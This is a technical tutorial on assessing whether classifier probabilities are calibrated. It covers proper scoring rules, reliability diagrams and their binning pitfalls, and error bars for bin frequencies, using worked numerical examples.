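# Calibration of Classifier Probabilities: Reliability Diagrams, Binning Error, and Why Random Forests Are Often Miscalibrated

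## What it means for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a tumour to malignant or benign. Most classifiers also give the class of interest, called the positive class, a number between 0 and 1 that people naturally read as a probability. This is safe only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The idea comes from weather forecasting and is decades older than machine learning, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues recount in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (2021). One dry day doesn't make a forecast of an 80% chance of rain wrong, but it is wrong if rain falls on only half of such days over a long run.

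Many classifiers are miscalibrated. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) lists support vector machines, boosted trees and deep neural networks among the documented examples. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, are reputed to be better calibrated, but Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, found no comprehensive study to support this.

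Until someone has compared the number with outcomes, "score" is a safer word for it than "probability". Write Y = 1 for a positive case and Y = 0 for a negative one. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that its score takes,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p.

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, for every score p, a fraction p of the cases that receive that score are positive. This condition applies to groups of cases.

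### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive from negative cases, regardless of their numerical values. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, it can stay the same even when the scores are badly wrong as probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every score from their ovarian cancer model by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk appear safe but leave the AUROC unchanged.

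Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. If half of all cases are positive, a model that ignores its input and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases given that score are positive. But its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Shaker and Hüllermeier give the example of a predictor that assigns every home team a 60% chance of winning in a league where home teams win 60% of matches. Any model that always outputs the average rate is calibrated. Berta and colleagues therefore warn against judging a correction method by calibration alone, since replacing every score with the average rate would calibrate any classifier but remove its ability to discriminate.

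A model that gives 0.6 to every positive case and 0.4 to every negative one has an AUROC of 1, and a cut at 0.5 classifies every case correctly. But its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, because all of the cases scored 0.6 are positive and none of those scored 0.4 are. Changing 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would make this model perfect, while no such change would help the constant model, because it gives every case the same score.

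### Calibrated scores and true probabilities

Among the patients to whom a calibrated classifier gives 0.6, 60% have cancer, but 0.6 need not be any one patient's probability of having it. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call reading it that way a common confusion and give a counterexample in which everybody in one half of the group has cancer but only 20% of the other half do. The score of 0.6 is then too low for everyone in the first half and too high for everyone in the second.

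Decision trees can easily give the same probability to groups of cases with different positive rates. A tree sends each case to a leaf and outputs the share of positive training cases there, so two leaves may both output 1/4. Calibration then requires that a quarter of the new cases reaching the two leaves together are positive. This would hold if the leaves received equally many of these cases and the positive rate were 15% in one leaf and 35% in the other.

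"True probability" here means the frequency of positives among all cases with exactly the same features, so it depends on which features the model has. A patient's probability given age and sex will usually differ from the probability given age, sex and a blood test. Nobody can observe the true probability directly for real patients, because each one either has the disease or doesn't. Medical statisticians use the term "strong calibration" when scores match the true probability for every combination of features, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe this as a utopian goal in *Calibration*.

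### Proper scoring rules

Since calibration alone can reward a useless model, evaluators also want a single number that penalises any departure from the true probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Log loss instead takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

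Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the model reports the true probability and at no other value. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is q and the model outputs p, the expected loss is

p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero at p = q. The average absolute error |p − y| is not generally minimized at p = q. With q = 0.3, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0, so a model scores better by reporting a 30% risk as zero.

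The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. A positive case scored at 0.01 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum. If the score is exactly 0, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log loss is infinite, which is why Berta and colleagues rank calibration methods by Brier score.

A Brier score is hard to interpret by itself because even a perfect model's score includes the leftover term q(1 − q). Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated cases whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and perfect predictions still had a median Brier score of 0.167. Low scores are also easier to get when the event is rare. A constant predictor that always outputs the average rate r scores r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when half the cases are positive but only 0.09 when a tenth are. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions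 of osteoporosis (a 7% rate) that were all 0.1 too high scored 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking (a 26% rate) scored 0.168. Brier scores are therefore rarely worth comparing except between models on the same data, and a low score is not evidence of calibration.

### Three parts of the loss

The expected value of a strictly proper scoring rule splits into three non-negative parts. Let S be the score, C the frequency of positives among all cases with that score, and Q the true probability of the individual case. For the Brier score,

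E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

- **Calibration loss**, E[(S − C)²], is the gap between a score and the observed frequency in the group that shares it.
- **Grouping loss**, E[(C − Q)²], is the spread of true probabilities inside such a group. The cancer patients who all scored 0.6 are a case of it.
- **Irreducible loss**, E[Q(1 − Q)], is the randomness that would remain if every true probability were known.

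Log loss splits the same way, with a different measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) in place of the squared gap.

Shaker and Hüllermeier give an example with eight equally likely points in a row. The true probabilities of the positive class are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the left half and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the right half. A decision tree trained on a handful of cases splits the row in the middle and outputs 0.8 for the left half and 0.2 for the right. Shaker and Hüllermeier use Brier's original definition, which adds up the squared errors for both classes, so in the two-class case every figure is double what it would be if only one class were counted.

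The right half mirrors the left, so the left is enough. Its average true probability is 0.75 and the score is 0.8. The squared gap is 0.0025, which doubles to a calibration loss of 0.005. The four true probabilities lie 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15 away from 0.75; the mean of the squares is 0.0125, and the grouping loss is 0.025. The mean of Q(1 − Q) is 0.175, for an irreducible loss of 0.35. Together:

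0.38 = 0.005 + 0.025 + 0.35.

Almost all of the loss is noise that no model could remove. Without the split, the tree would predict 0.5 for every point. Its calibration loss would be 0 and its grouping loss 0.15, for a total loss of 0.50 once the noise is included. The tree with the split is better even though it is slightly miscalibrated, so choosing a tree's size means balancing calibration loss against grouping loss.

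*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that applying a function to a finished score can reduce the total loss only by lowering the calibration loss. Lowering the grouping loss requires changing the score itself so that it keeps more of the information in the features, and lowering the irreducible part requires richer features or better data. In the tree example, perfect recalibration would therefore reduce the loss by 0.005 out of 0.38.

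### Overconfidence, underconfidence, slope and intercept

Miscalibration takes a few common forms. A classifier is overconfident when its scores lie too close to 0 and 1 compared with the observed frequencies, and underconfident when they lie too close to the average rate of positives. The model that outputs only 0.4 and 0.6 is extremely underconfident. Scores can also be too high or too low across their whole range, which is a separate problem.

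Statisticians measure these faults on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and 0.1 about −2.2. They then fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the scores:

log-odds of P(Y = 1) = a + b × (log-odds of the score).

The fitted b is the calibration slope. Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are overconfident, and a slope above 1 means they are underconfident. The calibration intercept is the fitted value of a when b is fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the scores are too high on average.

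If the slope is 0.63 and the intercept is 0, a score of 0.9 goes with an observed frequency of about 0.80, and a score of 0.1 with about 0.20. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues report a slope of 0.63 for a model of coronary artery disease tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, so the model's risks were both too extreme and too high. Slopes below 1 are typical of overfitting, where a model has fitted random noise in its training data. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a check of four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries, found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37. When Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested the ovarian cancer model on 894 women, its slope was 0.93, close to ideal, but its intercept was 0.81, and 23% more of the women had cancer than the scores implied.

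Slope and intercept fit a straight line to a relationship that may be curved, so a classifier can score too high in one range and too low in another and still have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. The slope can't be estimated for the constant predictor, because its log-odds never vary. For the 0.4/0.6 model, the fitted slope grows without limit, because no finite slope turns 0.6 into 1.

### A treatment threshold

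Miscalibration causes harm when someone acts on the predicted probability. Suppose p is a person's predicted probability of falling ill without treatment. Treating someone who would otherwise fall ill brings a benefit B, and treating someone who would have stayed well does harm H. Treatment is worthwhile on average when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p is above H / (H + B). A 20% threshold therefore implies that the benefit is four times the harm. This rule assumes that p matches the actual frequency of illness among people given that prediction.

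British doctors have used a 20% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease as the threshold for treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models of that risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which an outside study had tested on 2 million UK patients. The models rank patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, so an evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have picked Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. Of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, QRISK2 puts 110 above the threshold and Framingham 206. Framingham would therefore lead doctors to treat nearly twice as many men, many of them at a real risk below the level that justifies treatment.

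A higher cut-off for Framingham would fix this one decision, but finding it would take outcome data, and every other threshold would need its own search. Calibrating the scores once, as Silva Filho and colleagues stress, serves all thresholds. Proper scoring rules also cover all thresholds. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use an old result that writes each such rule as a weighted sum of decision losses over all thresholds t, where a missed positive has loss 1 − t and a false alarm has loss t. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss uses the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), which puts far more emphasis on thresholds near 0 and 1.

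### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a classifier gives each case one score per class, and "calibrated" can mean several things. The weakest common version looks only at the top class. Among cases whose highest score is 0.8, the predicted class should be right 80% of the time. Class-by-class calibration applies the two-class definition to each class separately. Full-vector calibration is the strictest. Among all cases with the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, the classes must occur in those proportions. It implies both of the others but is hard to check, because few cases have exactly the same scores. Class-by-class calibration does not guarantee top-class calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues built a set of 40 cases in which each class is calibrated on its own, yet among the 20 cases with a top score of 0.4, the predicted class is right seven times rather than eight.

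## How a reliability diagram is built and read

Checking calibration requires many cases with the same score, which most classifiers don't produce. A score of 0.7312 may occur only once in a test set. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, attributes a long-standing difficulty to the fact that a forecast typically has zero probability of taking any one exact value. The usual solution is to group cases with similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of positives. A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, plots those shares against the average scores.

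Weather forecasters were pooling forecasts this way a century ago. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table, published by Hallenbeck in 1920, that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could produce such numbers reliably. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated, which is how the diagram got its name.

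### Building the diagram

A reliability diagram is built from labelled cases held out from training. A model that has memorised its training cases gives them scores near 0 and 1 that match their outcomes, so a diagram built from those cases would look far better than one built from new cases.

The evaluator cuts the range from 0 to 1 into bins and sorts the cases into them by score. A bin with n cases then yields two averages:

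mean score = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

observed frequency = (1/n) Σ yᵢ = positives / n.

Each bin becomes one point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration, and a histogram underneath shows how many cases each bin holds. *Probability calibration* in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn describes this layout.

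Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 test cases, and the evaluator uses five bins of width 0.2:

| Bin | Cases | Mean score | Positives | Observed frequency | Frequency minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 44 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 78 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 120 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.88 | 96 | 0.96 | +0.08 |

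The last column is each point's height above the diagonal. Chance alone could produce gaps of this size if the bin counts are small enough, so judging them requires error bars.

### Reading the shapes

The points in the example lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, forming an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. This is the usual sign of an underconfident classifier. Cases scored around 0.70 are positive 80% of the time and cases scored around 0.30 only 22% of the time, so both scores should be further from 0.5. Silva Filho and colleagues suggest reading the plot horizontally, since a modeller can change the scores but not the outcomes. Read this way, the lower points are too far to the right and the upper points too far to the left.

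The calibration slope shows the same pattern. If each case is given its bin's mean score, the fitted slope is about 1.4, well above the ideal of 1. The scores are about right on average, since they add up to 360 expected positives and there were 358.

Overconfidence produces an inverted S, in which the points start above the diagonal, flatten through the middle and end below it. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) reports both shapes in ten-bin diagrams for ten learning methods. Boosted trees gave an S on seven of eight problems, and their histograms showed scores crowded into the middle. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, gave the inverted S, with scores pushed towards 0 and 1. The histogram is therefore often a clue to the kind of distortion before the curve is drawn, but it isn't proof, because scores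 crowded into the middle are correct if the cases really are that uncertain.

A wrong average predicted rate puts the whole curve on one side of the diagonal. If a model's log-odds are all too high by 1, a score of 0.1 corresponds to an observed frequency of 0.04, a score of 0.5 to 0.27 and a score of 0.9 to 0.77. The curve lies below the diagonal, and the gap is widest near the middle because a shift in log-odds changes probabilities least near 0 and 1.

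Real diagrams often mix these faults. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, checked official US forecasts of whether a coming month or season would fall in the warmest, coolest, wettest or driest third of the 1961–90 record. For seasons starting about two weeks ahead, the forecasters gave the warmest third an average chance of 35%, and it occurred 49% of the time, because the late 1990s were warmer than the baseline. That lifted the curve above the diagonal. A straight line through the points also had a slope of 1.85, so the forecasters could have strayed further from one third than they did. For monthly rain and snow the slopes were 0.62 for dry months and 0.44 for wet ones, which is overconfident. (Wilks fits this slope to probabilities rather than log-odds, but a value of 1 is again the ideal.)

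For dry seasons roughly four to six months ahead, the slope was −0.46. When the curve is flat or falling, the forecasts fail at discrimination as well as calibration, because events no longer happen more often when their forecast probability is higher.

Reliability diagrams for classifiers with many classes are read differently. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version, which plots the share of correct predictions against the score of the predicted class. With two classes, this score is never below 0.5, so the left half of the plot is empty. Overconfidence appears as points below the diagonal across the whole range of scores, a pattern that on an ordinary diagram would mean the scores are too high on average.

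The number of cases in each bin matters as much as the shape of the diagram. In the example, the gap of −0.03 in the lowest bin looks trivial beside the +0.08 in the highest, but the lowest bin has four times as many cases. Xenopoulos and colleagues point out that two diagrams can look identical even when their average errors differ greatly, because a plain dot doesn't show how many cases it represents. Wilks drew thicker lines where there were more forecasts, left out points with fewer than ten, and put the histogram on a logarithmic scale so that rare forecasts remained visible.

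### Choosing the bins

The evaluator chooses the number of bins, and a different choice can change the diagram. Suppose the evaluator merges the three middle bins of the example into one that runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The merged bin holds 500 cases with a mean score of 0.480 and 242 positives, a frequency of 0.484. Its point sits almost exactly on the diagonal because the two largest gaps in the table, −0.08 and +0.10, cancel. With a single bin for all 1,000 cases, the classifier would look almost perfectly calibrated, with a mean score of 0.360 and a frequency of 0.358.

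Wide bins hide real errors, while very narrow bins show errors that are only noise. Splitting the top bin in half, for example, would leave about 50 cases in each part, so a single different outcome would move a point by 0.02. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) treats a diagram with a fixed number of bins as an exact picture of the binned scores, not of the original ones.

A small change in the number of bins can alter a reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams differ drastically, and the one with ten bins has a sharp upward spike caused by a sparsely filled bin. Ninety-two cases are very few for ten bins, but Dimitriadis and colleagues note that such instabilities can occur in large datasets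 too.

The main alternative to equal-width bins is equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of cases. In the example, each of five equal-count bins would hold 200 cases. The 400 cases with scores below 0.2 would fill two bins instead of one, so the diagram would show more detail in the range with the most cases. The top bin would combine the 100 cases above 0.8 with the 100 highest-scored cases between 0.6 and 0.8. If the scores between 0.6 and 0.8 are evenly spread, the top bin would run from about 0.67 to 1. A reader who cares about cases scored above 0.9 would learn less from this wider bin.

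The two schemes can lead to opposite conclusions. Xenopoulos and colleagues plot one model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but clearly miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem for language models that state their confidence as a number. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gap from the diagonal differed between the schemes by up to 0.037 for the same answers, because the stated values clustered on a few numbers. On a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01.

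Equal-count bins are also sensitive to repeated scores. If many cases share a score at a boundary between bins, the diagram depends on which bin they go into. Dimitriadis and colleagues give this as the typical reason equal-count diagrams remain unstable. A forest of ten trees that each vote 0 or 1 can output only eleven different scores, so ties at boundaries are common.

*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses a compromise between equal-width and equal-count bins. It starts with 101 fine bins and merges them into roughly equally filled ones, but lets no bin span more than 0.1. Most storm probabilities are close to zero, so purely equal-count bins would have put the sparse upper range into one broad, misleading bin. For a new dataset, the easiest precaution is to draw the diagram using both schemes, each with several numbers of bins, and to trust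 only the features that appear in every version.

A pooled reliability diagram can hide miscalibration within groups of cases, whatever the binning scheme, so each group needs its own diagram. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a recipe for correcting one model's confidence scores, has a pooled diagram close to the diagonal. But when it splits the cases by type of decision, the model is underconfident by 0.05 in one group and overconfident by 0.22 in another.

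### Why the point belongs at the mean score

Some diagrams place each point at the middle of its bin rather than at the mean score. *Probability Verification*, a page from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, labels its 10% bins by their midpoints, from 5% to 95%. Using the midpoint creates gaps that the classifier did not cause. The lowest bin of the example has a mean score of 0.08 and a midpoint of 0.10. If 8% of its cases had been positive, the bin's scores would have been right on average, but the midpoint plot would show an error of 0.02.

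Plotting a bin at its midpoint instead of its mean score distorts the diagram more when events are rare. Suppose every case in a bin from 0 to 0.1 has a score of 0.01, and 1% are positive. The scores match the observed frequency, but plotting the bin at 0.05 makes them appear to overestimate the risk fivefold. Using the midpoint can also shrink a real gap. In the top bin of the example, moving the point from 0.88 to 0.90 reduces the gap from 0.08 to 0.06. Plotting the mean score avoids these distortions whenever the individual scores are available.

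### Diagrams without a choice of bins

The CORP diagram of Dimitriadis and colleagues (consistent, optimally binned, reproducible, and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm) determines its bins from the data. It assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, and it uses isotonic regression to draw the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes. The algorithm finds this curve by merging neighbouring groups until their frequencies stop falling. Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the observed frequency in that bin.

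For Niamey, the diagram of a leading European weather model with 52 ensemble members has two long flat stretches. The rain frequency is 0.125 for forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 and 0.481 for forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52, so rain was no more frequent after a forecast of 81% than after one of 40%. The model's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for a constant forecast of the average rate. Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute 0.066 of the model's score to miscalibration, so replacing each forecast with its value on the CORP curve would lower the score to 0.200. This overstates the improvement, because the curve and the score come from the same 92 days.

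As the data grow, CORP's curve converges to the true one, which a diagram with a fixed number of bins generally does not do for continuous scores. In simulations CORP had the smallest error at every sample size, except that a handful of bins did slightly better when the true curve was nearly flat. Its weak point is the assumption that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. If the frequency does fall, for instance because one group of cases gets scores that are too high, CORP draws a flat stretch where the dip should be. Dimitriadis and colleagues reply that practitioners routinely dismiss dips as artefacts. That is usually sensible with small samples, but less so with many thousands of cases.

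*Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) recommends another option, the kernel-smoothed diagrams of Błasiok and Nakkiran, which replace bins with a weighted average over nearby scores. The evaluator must still choose how wide a range of scores to average over, and Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues object in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (2022) that this brings back the trade-off between noise and detail.

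Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid it by adding up the errors instead of averaging them locally. They sort the n cases from lowest to highest score and compute, for each k,

C(k) = (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the k lowest-scored cases.

The cumulative-difference plot shows C(k) against k/n. Each case moves the curve up or down by its own error, so the slope over any stretch is the average miscalibration there. A calibrated classifier gives a roughly flat line near zero. A falling line means the scores are too high, and a rising line means they are too low.

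In the example, the curve starts at 0 and falls to −0.012 after the 400 lowest-scored cases and −0.028 after 600. It then rises to −0.025 after 750, −0.010 after 900, and −0.002 at the end. Between cases 400 and 600 it falls by 0.016 over a fifth of the data, a slope of −0.08, which is the gap for the second bin in the table. An underconfident classifier therefore produces a valley, and an overconfident one produces a hill. The curve's height matters only at the end point, where it equals the average rate of positives minus the average score.

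The horizontal axis of the cumulative plot counts cases, so score ranges with more cases take up more of its width. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues plotted the top-class scores of an image classifier on 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. A third of the scores were 0.97 or higher. On an ordinary diagram they occupy a narrow strip at the right edge, while the cumulative plot gives them a third of its width and shows that they are well calibrated. However, a reader can't look up a score of 0.7 on the cumulative plot and read off the matching frequency, which is what a doctor or forecaster usually wants to know. The ordinary diagram or the CORP curve is easier to use for that.

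## Error bars on a calibration curve: Poisson, binomial and a test of the whole curve

The top bin of the five-bin example has 100 cases with a mean score of 0.88, and 96 of them are positive. Another 100 cases from the same source would probably contain a few more or fewer positives, even with the same classifier. An error bar shows how large this chance variation is, and so whether the gap of 0.08 between the mean score and the fraction of positives deserves attention. Two formulas are in common use, and for this bin the Poisson formula gives ±0.098 and the binomial formula gives ±0.020.

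### Poisson and binomial bars

The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. Its variance equals its mean, so a count of k has a standard deviation of about √k. Dividing by the number of cases n gives the Poisson bar for the observed frequency f = k/n:

Poisson bar = √k / n = √(f / n).

The binomial distribution describes the number of positives among a fixed number of cases. If each case is positive with probability q, independently of the others, the count has variance nq(1 − q), and the frequency has variance q(1 − q)/n. Nobody knows q, so the usual formula puts the observed frequency in its place:

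binomial bar = √(f(1 − f) / n).

Both bars extend one standard deviation ("one sigma") to each side. The Poisson bar is wider than the binomial bar by a factor of 1/√(1 − f), which is 1.05 at f = 0.1, 1.41 at f = 0.5, 3.2 at f = 0.9 and 5 in the top bin, where f = 0.96.

The Poisson bar is too wide because a Poisson count has no upper limit, while a bin of 100 cases cannot contain 101 positives. In the top bin, the Poisson bar runs from 0.86 to 1.06, even though no frequency can exceed 1. When positives are rare, the limit hardly matters, and the binomial distribution approaches the Poisson as n grows and q shrinks. For a fraud detector or a screening test whose bins all have frequencies below 0.1, either formula works.

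Particle physicists face the same choice when they measure a detector's efficiency, the share of particles that it identifies. In an example from *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), a detector identifies 900 of 1,000 positrons. One colleague takes √900 = 30 and reports 90.0 ± 3.0%. Another takes √100 = 10, from the missed positrons, and reports 90.0 ± 1.0%. The second error bar is close to the binomial value of ±0.9% because misses are the rare events here. Counting negatives likewise corrects the Poisson bar near f = 1. The top bin has four negatives, so the bar becomes √4/100 = 0.020, almost exactly the binomial value.

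A defender of Poisson bars might reply that n isn't really fixed, since the number of test cases that land in a bin is also a matter of chance. Dembinski and Schmelling (2021), in *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments*, worked through this case. If the total is a Poisson count, then the k positives and the m negatives are two independent Poisson counts, with variances k and m. The frequency is k/(k + m), and the standard rule for propagating errors gives

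variance of f = (m²k + k²m) / n⁴ = km / n³ = f(1 − f) / n,

which is the binomial variance again. The exact calculation differs noticeably only when a bin has fewer than about ten cases.

### Bins with no positives, and exact intervals

Both formulas give a bar of zero width when k = 0, and the binomial formula also does so when k = n. Ullrich and Xu (2008), in *Treatment of Errors in Efficiency Calculations*, point out that a zero-width bar after a single failed trial would absurdly imply complete certainty that the success rate is zero. The problem arises because the formulas use f in place of q. A bin of 20 cases with a true rate of 2% will contain no positives about two-thirds of the time, and both formulas then estimate the variance as zero.

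Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, considers this less of a problem because a zero-width interval exactly describes a count of zero. But readers of a reliability diagram use the bars to judge what the true frequency might be, so a zero-width bar misleads them. Porter still recommends Garwood's intervals, as does *Reporting Results in High Energy Physics Publications* (2019), which calls √k too optimistic for counts below about ten and asks for bars on empty bins too.

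Garwood's upper limit is the Poisson mean at which the probability of a count of k or fewer is α/2, and the lower limit is the mean at which the probability of k or more is α/2. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, and with k = 0 the upper limit is 3.7 events, or 3.7/n as a frequency. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", applies the same construction to the binomial distribution, so its upper limit never exceeds 1.

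The Wilson interval takes another route. It contains every rate q for which the observed frequency lies within z standard deviations, where the standard deviation comes from q itself and not from f:

|f − q| ≤ z √(q(1 − q) / n).

Solving for q gives the limits

[f + z²/2n ± z √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1 for a one-sigma interval and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The four methods give these 95% intervals:

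| Positives | Poisson bar | Binomial bar | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.161 | 0 to 0.168 |
| 20 of 400 | 0.028 to 0.072 | 0.029 to 0.071 | 0.033 to 0.076 | 0.031 to 0.076 |
| 96 of 100 | 0.768 to 1.152 | 0.922 to 0.998 | 0.902 to 0.984 | 0.901 to 0.989 |

Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, whatever that rate is, but they are too wide on average. Wilson intervals come close to the stated coverage on average but fall short for some rates. Dembinski and Schmelling prefer Wilson for plots with many bins. If a curve is correct, about two-thirds of the one-sigma bars should cross it, and with Clopper-Pearson bars the share would always be higher. *Calzone* (Fan, Pennello and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package from the US Food and Drug Administration that draws Wilson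 intervals on reliability diagrams. Clopper-Pearson is safer when someone needs a guaranteed limit, for example on the failure rate among cases that a model has classified as safe.

### The spread a calibrated model would show

An error bar around the observed frequency shows where the true frequency could plausibly lie. To check calibration, we instead assume the scores are right and calculate how far the observed frequency would fall from them by chance.

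An error bar around the observed count can give a very different impression from the spread expected under the theory. Aggarwal and Caldwell (2011), in *Error bars for distributions of numbers of events*, use invented data in which a theory predicts an average of 0.011 events in a bin and the experiment records two. A bar of ±√2 around the observed two reaches down to 0.6, so the theory appears to be off by little more than one sigma. But if the theory were right, two or more events would occur only about 6 times in 100,000. Aggarwal and Caldwell therefore draw the spread around the prediction.

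For a reliability diagram, the prediction is the diagonal. If the classifier is calibrated, a case with score pᵢ is positive with probability pᵢ and contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the count. The frequency in the bin then has variance

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n².

When only the mean score p of a bin is available, p(1 − p)/n is a good substitute. It is slightly too large because it ignores the differences between scores within the bin. For the lowest bin of the example, if the scores were spread evenly over its width of 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 2% too large.

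The top bin has √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 0.032, so its gap of 0.08 is 2.5 times what chance would typically produce. The table compares all five gaps with this spread and with the Poisson bar:

| Bin | Gap | Calibrated-model spread | Gap in spreads | Poisson bar | Gap in Poisson bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.014 | −2.2 | 0.011 | −2.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.032 | −2.5 | 0.033 | −2.4 |
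| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.02 | 0.041 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.10 | 0.037 | 2.7 | 0.073 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | +0.08 | 0.032 | 2.5 | 0.098 | 0.8 |

Four of the five gaps are more than two standard deviations from zero when the spread is calculated correctly. With the Poisson bars, the two lowest bins still look suspicious, but the top two gaps are only 1.4 and 0.8 standard deviations from zero, so the error at the high end no longer stands out. Someone who trusted these bars would conclude that only the low scores need correcting.

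The ordinary binomial bar errs in the other direction at the top. It uses f = 0.96 instead of the predicted 0.88, so it is only 0.020 wide and makes the gap look like 4.1 standard deviations. The Wilson interval avoids this problem because, by definition, it reaches the diagonal exactly when the gap is at most z standard deviations, calculated as if the model were calibrated. This holds if the scores in the bin are all equal or nearly so. A diagram with Wilson bars therefore supports both readings.

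### Consistency bars

The formula for the spread treats each bin as fixed and its frequency as roughly normal. Simulation needs neither assumption. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, introduced a resampling method for this purpose, which works as follows:

1. Draw a new set of scores, with replacement, from the classifier's actual scores.
2. Give each one a simulated outcome that is positive with probability equal to its score, so that the simulated classifier is calibrated by construction.
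3. Bin the results and record the frequency in each bin.
4. Repeat many times, and mark the range that contains, say, the middle 95% of the frequencies for each bin.

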